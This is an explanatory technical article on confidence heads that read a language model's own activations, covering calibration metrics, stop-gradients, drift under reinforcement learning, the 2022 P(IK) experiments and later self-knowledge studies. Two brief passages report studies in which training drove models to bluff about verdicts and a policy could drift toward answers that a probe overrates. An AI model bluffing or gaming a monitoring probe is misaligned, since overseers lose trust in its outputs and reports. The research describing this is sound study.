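# Confidence heads that share a network with the policy they assess

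## What a confidence head is and how training can change it

A confidence head is a small extra output on a neural network. It produces a number between 0 and 1, intended to be the probability that the network's answer is correct. People use this number to decide when a system should withhold an answer or which answers an expert should check. The head uses the same internal activations that the network uses to produce its answer, rather than processing the problem separately, so it needs little extra computation. But further training to improve the network's answers can change those activations, and therefore what the head's number means, even if the head itself stays the same.

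Take a language model that answers a question. Reinforcement learning has a word for whatever chooses the actions, the *policy*, and here the policy is the model that writes the answer. Its layers turn the text into long lists of numbers, the activations. The last of these lists, $h$, determines the next word. A linear confidence head reads $h$ as well:

$$p = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights as long as $h$, $b$ is a single number, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The layers that compute $h$, called the *trunk*, serve both outputs. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the same construction for models that score answers, in which a linear layer turns the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into one number. If $h$ has 2,560 entries, the head has 2,561 adjustable numbers,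 while the trunk typically has billions.

To fit the head, researchers run the policy on questions with known answers, store $h$ each time, label each of the policy's answers $y = 1$ (correct) or $y = 0$ (wrong), and adjust $w$ and $b$ until $p$ predicts $y$. If the trunk stays fixed during fitting, they usually call the head a *probe*.

### Three things a head can predict

"The probability that the answer is correct" hides a choice of target.

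A head that reads $h$ at the end of the question, before the policy has written anything, can only estimate how likely the policy is to answer correctly. Language models pick their words partly at random, so if the policy answers a question correctly seven times out of ten, the head should output 0.7. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, named this estimate P(IK), for "probability that I know". Trunks do seem to carry the information that early. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applied a linear probe to the last token of each of 444 programming tasks. Given one task that the model's first attempt would pass and one that it would fail, the probe scored the passing task higher about 88% of the time, compared with about 66% for prompt length alone.

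A head that reads $h$ at the end of the answer has a different job because it can use the answer itself, which may be wrong even if the policy usually gets the question right. *CALIBER* (2026) makes a similar distinction for confidence stated in words, where the estimate's position in the text determines what information it can use. A high success rate at judging individual answers is easy to misread, though. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe tested across many questions can do well just by recognising the hard ones. Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question removes that shortcut.

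The third target is expected future reward, and a head that predicts it is a *value function*. At token $t$, its target is the average total reward still to come if the current policy continues from there. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, with no discount for delay, this is the probability that the final answer will be correct. But Lambert notes that value functions for language models usually predict the return after a penalty for diverging from the starting model, so their output need not be a probability. Their targets also change whenever the policy changes, whereas people often train correctness classifiers on a fixed set of labelled answers.

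### Scoring the scores

Suppose the policy answers ten questions and gets six right, and three different heads score the answers. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Correct? | Two-level head | Inflated head | Constant head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 3 | yes | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 4 | yes | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 5 | no | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
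| 6 | yes | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 7 | yes | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 8 | no | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| 9 | no | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| 10 | no | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Expected calibration error | | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| AUROC | | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

A head is *calibrated* if, for each score $p$ it gives, a fraction $p$ of the answers with that score are correct. The two-level head is calibrated because four of its five answers at 0.8 are correct, and two of its five at 0.4. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures miscalibration as a single number. It sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. For the inflated head, six answers score 0.05 below their accuracy of 1 and four score 0.85 above their accuracy of 0, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.05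 + 0.4 \times 0.85 = 0.37$. The result depends on the bins. If all ten answers go into one bin from 0.8 to 1, the same head's ECE drops to 0.31, because the scores that are too low partly offset those that are too high. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The table has 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The two-level head puts 12 in the right order and 2 in the wrong order and ties on 10, so its AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. The inflated head puts every pair in the right order, so its AUROC is 1, but someone who acts on every answer it scores above 0.8 will act on all four wrong ones.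 AUROC does not reveal this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

In real systems too, models that rank about equally well can differ in calibration. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compares two automatic judges built on the same network. Their AUROCs were close, at 0.956 and 0.943, but one judge's ECE was about half the other's (0.074 versus 0.141).

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, so lower is better, and both kinds of failure raise it. What makes it useful for training is that nobody can improve it, on average, by shading the numbers. Say an answer has a true probability $\pi$ of being correct and the head gives $q$. The expected penalty is

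$$\pi(1-q)^2 + (1-\pi)q^2 = (q-\pi)^2 + \pi(1-\pi).$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, and the squared term is zero only at $q = \pi$, so the expected loss is lowest only there. With $\pi = 0.7$, the average loss is 0.21 for a score of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.9, and 0.30 for 1. Statisticians call a measure with this property a *strictly proper scoring rule*. Cross-entropy, another common loss for training heads, is also strictly proper. ECE is not, since the constant head gets a perfect ECE of zero.

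Whether the leftover 0.21 counts as error depends on the head's target. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected Brier score measured against single answers equals the Brier score measured against the policy's success rate plus the variance in correctness across sampled answers. If the policy gets a question right 70% of the time, 0.7 is exactly the right score to give before it answers, and the 0.21 is all variance. A perfect judge of the finished answer would give 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't, for a Brier score of 0. So Brier scores can't be compared directly between heads with different targets.

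### Task reward and stop-gradient

Reinforcement learning from *task reward* trains the policy on problems whose answers a program can check. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Lambert describes the training as a cycle that samples several answers to each of many questions, shifts the weights to make the correct answers more likely, and repeats with the same questions. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for that question, so a question that the policy always gets right provides no learning signal. As Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, a reward for correctness does not depend on confidence, so a confident error receives the same reward as a hesitant one.

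A *stop-gradient* controls which weights a loss can change. Networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from a loss to find how each number that fed into it should change. For the linear head with a cross-entropy loss, the gradients are $(p-y)h$ for the weights $w$ and $(p-y)$ for $b$, and these change only the head. The gradient for $h$ is $(p-y)w$, which continues into the trunk and changes layers that also produce the answers. A stop-gradient on $h$ blocks it. According to the documentation of JAX, a programming library for machine learning, the function returns its input unchanged, but differentiation treats the result as a constant. The head therefore gives the same scores and learns as before, but its loss no longer changes the trunk. The activations the head receives still change if something else changes the trunk.

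### Three routes from training to the score

The most direct route is that the head's own loss changes the trunk. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) shows how large this effect can be, though its head copies words from earlier in the text rather than estimating confidence. Adding the head improved a small language model's prediction loss by 0.031 nats per token when the head's gradient flowed into the trunk, but by only 0.008 when a stop-gradient blocked it. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from the gradient's effect on the trunk.

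Training the policy's parameters for confidence could make its answers worse through such changes. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods that train confidence inside the policy with one that keeps it in separate parameters. The first two were 9.9 and 5.0 percentage points less accurate on mathematics problems. But both had the model write its confidence as text and trained it by reinforcement learning, so sharing parameters may not be the cause. Fan and colleagues also trained confidence in the policy's own parameters, but by direct regression on a continuous output, and achieved higher accuracy than the same two methods. Their method also includes a component meant to raise accuracy, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing either. Still, it makes it hard to believe that sharing parameters always lowers accuracy.

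Task reward can also change the trunk while the head stays the same, which is the easiest route to overlook. A *fixed head* is fitted once and then applied unchanged as the trunk continues training. *Drift* is any change in its scores that comes from the trunk. Suppose training adds the same vector $d$ to every $h$. Then $w \cdot h$ changes by $w \cdot d$ for every answer, which preserves the order of the scores but not their calibration. This is one way to get the inflated head in the table. If the trunk instead starts to encode correctness along a direction other than $w$, the ranking suffers too. A fixed head can also become miscalibrated even if no activation moves. If the policy learns to correctly answer four in five of the questions that used to score 0.4, a score of 0.4 is now too low.

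A *refitted head*, which is trained again on the current trunk with fresh labels, helps measure how much damage training has done. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed probes through GRPO training on a coding reward. These probes read information the model holds about its context, rather than correctness. The fixed probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The other half might be information that the trunk no longer holds or that a linear probe can no longer read, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

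Finally, the score can be part of the reward. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trains a policy to correct or retract its own false claims, using a reward that multiplies a probe's score by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic. The policy is then rewarded for raising the score, whether by being right more often or by drifting towards answers that the probe overrates. This drift can happen even when no gradient passes through the probe, because training still makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a milder use of the score, Fan and colleagues give more weight in the update to answers whose outcome was far from the predicted confidence, but the correctness check still determines which answers to reinforce.

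### What "honest" can mean for a head

People use the word "honest" in several ways in this area, even though a head has no intentions and so cannot lie. Kadavath and colleagues use honesty as an umbrella term for calibration, self-knowledge and non-deceptiveness. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, use it for how often a model outputs the true verdict when an uncheckable false one would also be rewarded. In one of their settings, training drove models to bluff, but a linear probe fitted beforehand could still read the truth from the activations. The honesty of a policy is therefore separate from the honesty of a head on its trunk.

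A workable definition for a head is that its score remains the best estimate, given the trunk's representation $h$, of the probability that the current policy's answer is correct. That is, $p = P(\text{correct} \mid h)$, where the current policy supplies both the answers and $h$. Fan and colleagues define their ideal readout similarly, relative to the information available when the model gives its confidence. If nothing in $h$ distinguishes a true date from a false one, a head that gives 0.5 to both still meets this definition.

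Calibration is a weaker condition than honesty. It requires only $P(\text{correct} \mid p) = p$, meaning that each score is right on average over the answers that receive it. An honest head is always calibrated, but so is the constant head in the table, which is useless for choosing which answers to check. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give a medical example in *Beyond calibration*. A calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer, but the group may combine some people who all have it with others of whom only 20% do. They call the resulting error *grouping loss*, and it adds to the Brier score separately from miscalibration. The constant head's grouping loss is at least 0.04, which is the average squared distance of the two-level head's scores from 0.6 and also the difference between the two heads' Brier scores.

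The two-level head may not be honest either. If all three heads use the same trunk, the inflated head shows that the trunk fully separates these right answers from the wrong ones, so the best estimates would be near 1 and near 0. In practice, ten answers are far too few to conclude this. The inflated head is also the easiest of the three to repair. Mapping 0.95 to 1 and 0.85 to 0 reduces its Brier score to zero without changing $w$ or the trunk. Remapping can't do this for the constant head, because it gives every answer the same score.

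Nobody can compute $P(\text{correct} \mid h)$ exactly, so in practice a refitted head has to serve as an estimate of it. If a fixed head matches a refitted one on fresh answers from the current policy, there is little sign that drift has done harm. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* uses the word "honest" on weaker evidence. Its judge was calibrated on answers from four other models, then frozen, and it stayed fairly well calibrated as the policy's answers changed during training. This is useful, but it doesn't show how much better an estimate the same activations would have allowed.

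### Four arrangements

Builders can decide which of these routes to leave open. The cases fall into four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Does the head's loss change the trunk? | Does task reward change the trunk that the head reads? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen trunk | no | no |
| Shared trunk with stop-gradient | no | yes |
| Joint training | yes | yes |
| Separate copy | only in the copy, if at all | no |

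The score can enter the reward in any of them except the frozen trunk, where nobody is training the policy.

Probes are usually trained on a frozen trunk. Because the policy no longer changes, the head can become less accurate only if the questions change. Yang and colleagues compared several ways to estimate a model's chance of success and found that linear probes offered a good balance between quality and the compute they need to run.

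Ni and colleagues use the stop-gradient arrangement with a head slightly larger than a linear one. The head is a four-layer network trained on the activations and checked answers that reinforcement learning already produces, and its loss does not update the policy. It adds about 0.2 milliseconds to a response that takes 372 milliseconds to generate. Because the head keeps training on newer answers, it can adapt as the trunk changes, unlike a fixed head.

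Fan and colleagues train the confidence estimate and the policy jointly. They reserve two tokens in the model's vocabulary instead of adding a layer, and compute confidence as the sigmoid of the difference between the tokens' raw scores. In a standard language model each raw score is a linear function of $h$, so this amounts to a linear head whose loss is backpropagated through the whole trunk.

A separate copy can take several forms. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the entire model together with its P(IK) head, so the head sat on a modified trunk and predicted the success of the original model. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), the value function is commonly a second copy of the model that trains alongside the policy. *Drop the Act* (2026) keeps its copy frozen. The policy writes its reasoning, the untouched base model reads the same text, and a probe scores the base model's activations.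 Training the policy cannot change those activations for a given text, though it can change which texts the probe has to score. This requires a second pass through a full-sized model, and the probe has no access to what the policy's own trunk has learned during training.

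## The P(IK) head of 2022: predicting whether a model knows an answer

Much of the later work on confidence heads in language models builds on the P(IK) experiments of Kadavath and colleagues, which tested whether a model can learn to predict, from a question alone, how often its own answers will be correct. The models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters and were trained only to predict text, without reinforcement learning. Their accuracy figures are now dated. Even for the largest model, few problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, had a success rate above one half. In 2026, the 2.6-billion-parameter model in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* gets about 95% of its GSM8K answers right. The design of the P(IK) experiments is less dated, and later studies have repeated the most interesting one several times.

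### Thirty answers per question

The training questions came from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1, meaning the model picks each token with the probability it assigns to that token. A program marked the answers by comparing strings, so the prompt began with ten other trivia questions and their answers to show the model the right format. If 20 of the 30 answers were correct, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know".

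The copies look clumsy, but they give the head the right target. If the head outputs $p$ for this question, the cross-entropy loss over the 30 copies is

$$-20\log p - 10\log(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $20/p = 10/(1-p)$, so the loss is lowest at $p = 20/30$, the share of correct answers. This share is only an estimate of the true success rate. If the true rate is two thirds, the share among 30 samples has a standard error of about 0.09. Training needed unusually large batches of 7,680 copies, partly because of this noise.

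The head produces a number at every token, but the researchers used only the number at the last token of the question in the loss. At test time they read the number at that same token, before the model had written any of its answer. They also tried having the model state its confidence as a percentage in words, but dropped this after early experiments showed no major gain from adding examples to the prompt.

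A model can have a high success rate on a question without knowing the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random from that range will be right about three times in four.

The trained predictor is a modified copy of the model whose success it predicts, because fine-tuning updated the entire network together with the head, at a third of the learning rate used in pretraining. Using the predictor therefore requires two full-sized networks, one to answer and one to score, although scoring takes only a single pass over the question.

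Fine-tuning can build features that the original trunk never had, so a good score from the fine-tuned copy doesn't show how much information about success the original activations already contained. Kadavath and colleagues also never tested a head on a trunk that was still being trained on task reward, because the model that answered the questions stayed fixed. They warn that models fine-tuned for a specific purpose will be less well calibrated, and that some of their methods may not work as well on such models.

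### Good ranking, poor calibration

The largest model's head was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. Kadavath and colleagues then applied it, without further training, to arithmetic, Python functions that had to pass tests, GSM8K, and LAMBADA, in which the model fills in a missing word in a passage. For comparison, they trained another head on trivia, arithmetic, Python, and LAMBADA. Neither head's training data included GSM8K.

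| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Both measures compare the head's score with a yes-or-no label for whether the model got the question right in more than half of its samples. As a result, a head that gives 0.6 to a question with a 60% success rate incurs a Brier penalty of 0.16, even though it is exactly right about P(IK).

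Arithmetic is the clearest case of good ranking with poor calibration. The trivia-trained head ranked arithmetic problems better than it ranked trivia, but its Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times that of the head trained on arithmetic. Remapping the scores would presumably fix most of this miscalibration. It would help much less on LAMBADA, where the head's ranking was not much better than chance (AUROC 0.606). The head gave low scores to nearly everything in LAMBADA, and the resulting Brier score of 0.431 is far worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get. The GSM8K Brier scores look respectable only because the model failed most of the problems, so the head's low scores were usually close to the outcome.

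Outside trivia, the head was mostly underconfident, but training on the four tasks moved its GSM8K scores from mostly too low to too high, even though calibration there improved overall. Someone who uses a head to decide when to withhold answers therefore can't depend on its errors being on the cautious side.

When the head was trained only on trivia, its AUROC on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python generally rose with model size.

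### Documents and hints

The head had learned from questions alone, so Kadavath and colleagues also tested it on prompts that included relevant information. For an obscure question about which state had founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the head predicted an 18% chance that the model knew the answer. The score rose to 78% when the Wikipedia article on Idaho's hall of fame came before the question. Across TriviaQA, adding the relevant article raised the average score, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

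For GSM8K, the hint was part or all of a worked solution. Scores generally rose as the hint revealed more of the solution, most consistently for the head trained on four tasks. Bad hints, which were the model's own failed attempts at the same problem, led to lower scores than good ones, though Kadavath and colleagues concede that they partly misled the head. A solution to a different problem lowered the score, so the head does not simply respond to extra text.

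These results suggest that the head responds to more than how obscure a question's subject is. But they don't show that it uses any information specific to its own model, because an article that contains the answer makes the question easier for every model.

### Later probes outside their training domain

Most later studies of transfer use probes on frozen trunks, so fine-tuning no longer confounds the result. In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) ran six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on TriviaQA. For each model, they averaged the activations at the end of the question separately for questions it got right and questions it got wrong, and used the difference between the averages as the direction $w$. A new question's score is the projection of its activations onto $w$. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this gave an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia, 0.88 on naming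 the country a city is in, 0.77 on Olympic medals, and 0.84 on simple sums such as 5 plus 2, but 0.50 on GSM8K, which is chance. The other five models scored between 0.53 and 0.60 on GSM8K, and adding more trivia questions to the training data made no difference.

The 2022 head showed a similar split, with 0.928 on arithmetic and 0.624 on word problems. For a large model, simple sums may be closer to recall than to reasoning, which would explain why arithmetic falls on the same side of the split as trivia.

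Cencerrado and colleagues also trained classifiers whose only input was an embedding of the question, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from its text. These classifiers beat the probe for five of the six models on trivia, but did worse in all but one case on questions about cities, notable people and medals. They had probably learned which kinds of trivia question the models tend to answer correctly, and that knowledge is of little use on a different dataset.

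A head trained on one type of task may fail on another partly because right and wrong answers are separated along different directions. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that these directions are nearly orthogonal for different types of task. If the direction for trivia is $w_1$ and the direction for maths is $w_2$, with $w_1 \cdot w_2 = 0$, then moving $h$ along $w_2$ doesn't change $w_1 \cdot h$, so the trivia head's output stays the same. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes to predict the outcome when a model checks its own answer. A probe trained on a task about whether one sentence follows from another reached an AUROC of 0.934 on TriviaQA, but a TriviaQA probe reached only 0.587 on that task. The angle between the two probes' directions is the same whichever way the transfer goes, so something else about the tasks must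 also matter, perhaps how widely the activations spread along each direction.

Yang and colleagues found that probes transferred reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain, especially in maths, but not consistently between factual recall and maths. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found no stable benefit from transferring probes between factual recall, logic and maths.

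In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) fitted probes that read finished answers and tested them on five datasets. Probes on hidden states averaged an AUROC of 0.868 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.739 on others. The average spread of the model's attention, a measure that needs no training, reached 0.736. The probes' drop may overstate the effect of transfer, since two of the five datasets served only as transfer tests and may be harder. Even so, a user with no labels from the new domain would have done almost as well with the attention measure as with the probe.

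A small amount of labelled data from a new dataset can correct a model's calibration, provided its ranking of answers transfers. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to judge answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and then applied it to TriviaQA. It ranked the answers as well as a model trained on TriviaQA (0.896 against 0.895), but its expected calibration error was higher (0.105 against 0.023). Remapping its scores with 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 examples, cut the error to 0.031. A trivia probe gives no ranking to remap on GSM8K, so the only remedy is to train a new probe. That needn't take many labels. Cencerrado and colleagues got robust performance from 160 questions, and in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* the direction stopped improving after about fifty labelled examples.

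### Self-knowledge or difficulty

A head that only recognises hard questions can appear to detect the model's self-knowledge, since hard questions are hard for most models. Kadavath and colleagues raise this objection themselves.

Trunks encode difficulty. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) trained linear probes to predict human difficulty ratings for competition maths problems, and the best predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the ratings. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) fitted probes for human difficulty and for the model's own success rate on the same activations. Human difficulty was easier to predict, and the two targets diverged as the model reasoned for longer. The success probe got worse with every increase in reasoning effort, and non-linear probes did not recover the loss. This is a problem for any head that reads only the question, because a reasoning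 model's success depends on a long text it has yet to write, whereas a trivia answer in 2022 was a few words long.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* held difficulty constant by comparing right and wrong answers to the same logic problem. A probe read the model's activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. It scored the correct attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it was detecting more than difficulty. But a fine-tuned language model that read the same 48 tokens as text did about as well, which means that much of the information was also in the text.

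That test is impossible for P(IK), because the head gives every answer to a question the same score. Kadavath and colleagues instead compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training data. One was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single pass mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. Each model was then trained separately for P(IK) on TriviaQA.

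Models A and B mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions, so the informative cases are those where they differed. On the 650 test questions that only A got right, A's head gave an average of 0.463 and B's gave 0.409. On the 826 that only B got right, A's head gave 0.408 and B's gave 0.477. Each head therefore gave a higher average to the questions its own model got right. If the heads had predicted only from a shared notion of difficulty, both would have given the same group the higher average. The differences are small, about 0.06, and all four averages are below 0.5, even though in each group one model got every question right.

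This still doesn't show that a head benefits from sharing its own model's trunk, because the heads had different labels as well as different trunks. A's head could have learned from its labels that A is good at geography, for example, and another network could have learned the same thing from the same labels.

### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model does

To separate the effect of the labels from that of the trunk, Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned each of two models, A and B, to predict A's success and, separately, B's. If a model's trunk holds private information about its own success, predictions should be better when the predictor starts from the model that wrote the answers.

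P(IK) predictions of model B's success were better when training started from B (AUROC 0.872) than from A (0.846). For A's success, the starting model made almost no difference, with an AUROC of 0.8633 from A and 0.8631 from B. Results were similar when the test included only questions where the models differed. Kadavath and colleagues call the findings mixed but encouraging.

Two effects could explain the four numbers. A head may do better when it starts from the model that wrote the answers, and also when it starts from B, which may just be a better trunk for this task. If each effect adds a fixed amount, both are about 0.013 AUROC. They cancel when A wrote the answers and add up when B did. Four numbers without error bars can't confirm this explanation, but more recent data make it look plausible.

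Xiao and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on MMLU with newer models. They fine-tuned each model with low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights) to predict from the question alone whether a given model would answer correctly. The table compares three of their pairs with the pair from 2022.

| Pair | Whose success the predictor estimates | AUROC starting from that model | AUROC starting from the other model |
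|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (Kadavath and colleagues) | A | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| | B | 0.872 | 0.846 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B (Xiao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B (Xiao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.730 | 0.737 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 0.728 | 0.703 |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B (Xiao and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 0.756 | 0.714 |
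| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.719 | 0.751 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness, and their table shows no consistent advantage. In each of their pairs, only one model predicts its own correctness better than the other model does. Averaging the two comparisons within each pair removes the effect of one trunk being better overall. The average advantage is positive in every pair, at 0.013 for the 2022 pair and about 0.013, 0.009 and 0.005 for the other three. With around 3,500 test questions, differences this small are roughly the size of sampling noise, so the results are consistent with a very small advantage or none, but not with a large one.

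Models seem to predict their own correctness better when they also train on records of other models' successes and failures. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether its own answers were correct, letting it read the answer as well as the question. Its AUROC was 0.835 after training on its own record and 0.867 after training on the records of eight models, including its own. The second predictor saw about eight times as many examples, which may account for some of the gain. Still, the other seven records should have helped much less if most of the useful information were private to each model.

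Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such tests hide private information because the models agree too often. Two models in their data were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a probe on one model's activations can predict the target model's success by predicting the first model's success. They fitted linear probes on frozen trunks, which also avoids the complication of fine-tuning, and compared probes on the target model's activations with probes on other models' activations. On full test sets, Gemma-2-9B was the only one of their main models whose success was predicted better from its own activations than from other models' activations, and its activations were usually the best for predicting the other models' success too.

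Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where the two models differed, much as in the 2022 comparison of A and B. On the factual datasets TriviaQA and HotpotQA, probes on the target's own activations now did better for all four models tested, by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC averaged over layers. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew with depth. In maths there was no advantage at any depth. They suggest that recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored, while the difficulty of a maths problem lies mostly in its structure, which is accessible to any model.

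The gap between the two probes is good evidence that activations carry some model-specific information about facts, but it overstates how much a user would gain from reading the model's own trunk. On questions where the two models disagree, anything in the outside model's activations that indicates its own success predicts the opposite for the target, so the outside probe does worse than it would on ordinary questions.

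Studies of behaviour other than correctness have had mixed results. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own outputs, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. Llama-3.1-70B predicted its own behaviour with a 17% accuracy advantage over GPT-4o, which had been trained on the same records of that behaviour. The advantage held only on simple tasks. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers help to predict its behaviour better than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. But when *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's, neither had an advantage in predicting itself. Even if the positive results hold up, they may not carry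 over to P(IK), because correctness depends heavily on the question, which every model can read, while the second character of an output depends on the particular model.

Sharing a trunk therefore seems to add little information for predicting success before an answer: around 0.01 AUROC on ordinary questions, perhaps somewhat more on facts that some models have stored and others haven't, and nothing measurable in maths. Once the answer is available, an outside model can be clearly better. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-72B judged Llama3-70B's answers with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.788 for Llama3-70B itself, probably because Qwen more often knew the right answer. All of these policies had stopped training, so the comparisons don't show how a shared trunk performs while reinforcement learning is still changing it. The stronger argument for sharing is that a head needs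 few extra resources, but the 2022 design lost most of that advantage by requiring a second full-sized network.

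## Image classifiers: heads that predict their own network's errors

Two designs for image classifiers addressed the problem of a shared trunk in 2019, three years before the P(IK) experiments. Image classifiers learn from labelled images rather than task reward, but the problem is much the same. One design trained the head and the classifier together and, partway through training, stopped the head's gradient from reaching the trunk. The other trained the classifier first, froze it, and eventually gave the head its own trunk.

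A classifier already provides a confidence score that can be used instead of such a head's output. It computes a raw score for each of its $K$ classes, and the softmax function turns these scores into $K$ probabilities that sum to 1. The class with the highest probability is the answer, and that probability can serve as the confidence score.

### Predicting the loss to choose images for labelling

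*Learning Loss for Active Learning* (Yoo and Kweon, 2019) adds a small module to a network to predict the network's loss on an image without using the label. The module combines activations from several depths of the trunk into one number. In active learning, people label a small batch of images, a network trains on them, and a score determines which images people label next. Yoo and Kweon used the predicted loss as that score and had people label the images where it was highest, to get more out of a limited labelling budget. Since every network trains on some loss, the same module also works for tasks other than classification, such as locating the joints of a human body.

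The simplest way to train the module would be to minimise the squared error between the predicted and true losses. Yoo and Kweon tried this and got worse results than with earlier active-learning methods. The true losses shrink as the classifier improves, so the module mostly learned to follow their overall scale instead of learning which images were harder. Their solution was to compare images in pairs. If image $i$ has a higher true loss than image $j$, and the predicted losses are $\hat{l}_i$ and $\hat{l}_j$, the module's own loss is

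$$\max(0,\; 1 - (\hat{l}_i - \hat{l}_j)).$$

This is zero only if the module scores the harder image at least 1 higher. Otherwise, training pushes $\hat{l}_i$ up and $\hat{l}_j$ down. Adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change this value, so the module no longer has to follow the shrinking average. But its output can only rank images, and is neither a probability nor an estimate of the loss in the original units.

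At first, the module's and the classifier's gradients both flow into the trunk. Yoo and Kweon apply a stop-gradient 60% of the way through training, so that the module's gradient no longer reaches the trunk. This happens after 120 of 200 epochs (passes through the labelled images) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and after 75 of 125 epochs for body joints.

They don't explain the cut, but the two losses suggest a reason. The classifier's gradient shrinks as it fits its training images, but the ranking loss still requires predictions at least 1 apart for two images whose true losses are 0.002 and 0.001. Late in training, the module could therefore become the main influence on the trunk and make it encode differences that hardly matter for classification. The cut prevents this. *Loss-based Sequential Learning for Active Domain Adaptation* (2022) deliberately lets the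 gradient through, on the grounds that training the trunk to predict loss improves the provisional labels for images from a new domain.

The table shows the results of the last round of labelling, in per cent. Entropy measures how evenly the softmax probabilities are spread over the classes. Core-set selection picks images that together cover the range of the network's activations.

| Task and measure | Random choice | Entropy | Core-set | Predicted loss |
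|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 87.64 | 90.59 | 90.10 | 91.01 |
| Object detection, mean average precision | 71.17 | 72.22 | 71.71 | 73.38 |
| Body joints, share located correctly | 78.62 | 78.99 | 79.85 | 80.46 |

The module put about 91% of pairs of CIFAR-10 test images in the right order, compared with roughly 70% for object detection and 75% for locating body joints. Yet its advantage over entropy was smallest on CIFAR-10, at 0.42 points. Entropy works well there because it is computed from the same probabilities as the classification loss, but it carries no information about whether a box or a joint is in the right place.

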